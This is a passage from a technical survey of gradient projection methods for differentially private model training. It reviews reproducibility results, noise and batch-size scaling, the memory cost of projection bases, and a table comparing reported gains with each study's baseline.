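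DP-GRAPE's large memory savings were relative to a version of DP-Adam that stores every per-sample gradient. Li and colleagues developed *ghost clipping*, which computes the lengths of these gradients without storing them. It needs an extra backward pass but uses almost as little memory as non-private training. Mulrooney and colleagues point out that DP-GRAPE also shrinks Adam's running averages, which ghost clipping does not, and that the two methods can be combined. Random projection therefore still saves memory, but less than the comparison with standard DP-Adam suggests.

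### What a reproducibility study found

Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 methods for private image classification that had claimed record accuracy. None of them projects gradients, although the accompanying survey covers several that do. The standard setup for training from scratch used a 16-layer Wide-ResNet, ε = 8, batches of 4,096, a clipping norm of 1 and 200 passes over the data. They averaged results over three runs and also varied the datasets, networks and privacy levels.

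The results were consistent with the original claims for all 11 methods, but only seven methods gave the full claimed improvement in new settings. The seven included large batches, augmented copies, hand-crafted features and pre-training on random patterns. The other four, which were two changes to clipping, an extra normalization layer and a method that trains only the first and last layers, did not give the full improvement in those settings.

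One of the seven, by Luo and colleagues, resembles TP-TopK. It fine-tunes the normalization layers, the classifier and a small share of the other weights, chosen by magnitude. Bao and Bindschaedler compared this selection with random subsets on a vision transformer. With 1% of the parameters selected, the two differed by at most 0.4 points on datasets of everyday objects, satellite images and skin lesions. Training the whole model gave results within about half a point of both. As in Zhang's experiments, careful selection improved little on random selection.

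On Caltech-256, a dataset with 256 kinds of objects, training the whole model for five passes gave 30.6% accuracy, training a random 1% of the parameters gave 31.6%, and training the last layer alone gave 80.7%. The random 1% contained only about four times as many parameters as the last layer, so the length of the noise cannot plausibly explain the 49-point difference between them. The whole-model runs were probably too short or had unsuitable settings for so many classes.

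The benefit of De and colleagues' techniques also depended on ε. On CIFAR-10, they raised accuracy by 6.1 points at ε = 8, 3.3 at ε = 1, 2.0 at ε = 0.5 and 0.2 at ε = 0.1. Projection often helps more at small ε, where these techniques improve the baseline least, although good learning rates and hand-crafted features still matter there.

Random variation can account for some small gains. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds at each privacy level. At ε = 8, the standard deviation was 0.93 points, and the best and worst runs were 4.5 points apart. If TP-TopK's results vary as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.76 points. Its learned choice beat the random one by 0.5 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, so no single difference is clearly more than chance. The results for different shares of active parameters are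 even less certain because each setting was run only once. Fine-tuning results varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.23 points.

### Large models and large batches

VaultGemma, Google's differentially private model with one billion parameters, was trained with ordinary DP-SGD, without projecting gradients into a subspace. Averaging over batches of about 518,000 sequences kept the norm of the noise vector to about 0.04 times the clipping norm.

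For a fixed σ, the length of the noise is proportional to √d/B, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need batches ten times as large as a model with 1 billion to keep the noise equally short. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, each update would use more than five billion tokens. The dataset would also have to grow, since otherwise each record would enter batches more often and the privacy loss would rise.

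A good subspace could in principle allow much smaller batches. If 0.1% of the dimensions captured half of the gradient's energy, projection would divide R by 500. VaultGemma could then use batches about 22 times smaller, or about 23,000 sequences, with the same noise-to-signal ratio. This calculation ignores the larger sampling error of a smaller batch, and it assumes that VaultGemma's gradients are as concentrated as those measured earlier in much smaller models.

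Storing and applying the basis is a more immediate obstacle. In a model with a billion parameters, keeping 0.1% of the dimensions means k = 1,000,000. An arbitrary basis V would then have 10¹⁵ entries and take up two petabytes at two bytes each. Projecting the gradient of one sequence would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, while computing that gradient takes roughly 6 × 10¹². Methods at this scale need a basis with more structure, such as the separate low-rank directions for each layer in RGP, random matrices generated from a seed, or a list of active parameters.

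Fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model with DP-GRAPE showed that projection with random matrices is feasible at that size, but without a DP-Adam run for comparison, it could not show whether projection improves accuracy.

### The record across studies

The table below gives the gain in percentage points over each study's own DP-SGD or DP-Adam baseline. Where a row has two values of ε, the gains are listed in the same order. For RGP on RoBERTa, the baseline is full fine-tuning with the standard objective.

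| Method and task | Trained parameters | ε | Source of subspace | Gain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected DP-SGD, MNIST | 25,000 | up to 0.42 | Public images | Positive, negative at larger ε | Learning rate tuned |
| PCDP-SGD, Fashion-MNIST | Small network | 0.23; 1.18 | Public images | +19.5; −2.3 | Same learning rate throughout |
| Projected DP-SGD, human poses | Later layers of a small transformer | 0.2; 0.8 | Public images | +14.6; +2.4 | Very sensitive to clipping norm |
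| GEP, CIFAR-10 from scratch | 270,000 | 2; 8 | Public images | +16.1; +18.5 | Weak |
| GEP, CIFAR-10 with pre-trained features | 40,960 | 0.1; 2 | Public images | +2.7; +1.4 | Strong |
| RGP, CIFAR-10 (Yu and colleagues) | 1.5 million | 8 | Earlier noisy updates | +7.5 | Weak, batches of 1,000 |
| RGP, BERT (Yu and colleagues) | 110 million | 8 | Earlier noisy updates | +18.2 | Software bug |
| RGP, RoBERTa (Li and colleagues) | 125 and 355 million | 8 | Earlier noisy updates | +0.2 on both | Strong |
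| DP-SFT with noisy search (Zheng and colleagues) | 125 million | 4 | One private epoch | +2 to +7 | Weak, batches of 32 |
| TP-TopK, CIFAR-10 | Probably 187,000 | 1; 8 | Private warm-up | +9.2; +4.3 | Weak |
| Random masks, CIFAR-10 | 187,000 and 550,000 | 1; 3 | Random | +0.8 to +2.6; +0.3 to +1.5 | Tuned |
| DP-GRAPE, CIFAR-10 (Mulrooney and colleagues) | 85 million | 1 to 8 | Random | −2.5 on average | Weak |
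| DP-GRAPE, RoBERTa-Large (Mulrooney and colleagues) | 355 million | 2 and 6 | Random | +1 on average | Scores from an earlier paper |

Every gain above ten points was measured against a baseline with a known or suspected problem. In the rows with numerical results against a strong or tuned baseline, the gains range from 0.2 to 2.7 points, and some of these may be real.

Projection helps most consistently when privacy is strong. In five of the six rows with two values of ε, it helped more at the smaller value, as the one-step theory predicts. The exception is GEP trained from scratch, which keeps the residual gradient. A badly chosen learning rate does more harm when noise is strong, so tuning could explain part of the pattern.

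The effect of small batches is harder to separate from the effect of weak baselines. RGP originally showed gains with batches of 500 to 1,000, and DP-SFT with batches of 32, but both baselines had other problems. A fair test would vary the batch size and retune the learning rate and clipping norm for each method at each size.

The table has no row for pre-training a large language model with a learned subspace. The largest model trained from scratch with one has 1.5 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth of VaultGemma's size. No row compares a public subspace with well-tuned full fine-tuning of a large language model, or a privately learned subspace with a strong baseline at ε below 1. RGP could fill part of the gap at larger scales, because its directions need little memory and use none of the privacy budget. With batches as large as VaultGemma's, the updates it learns those directions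 from would also be much less noisy.
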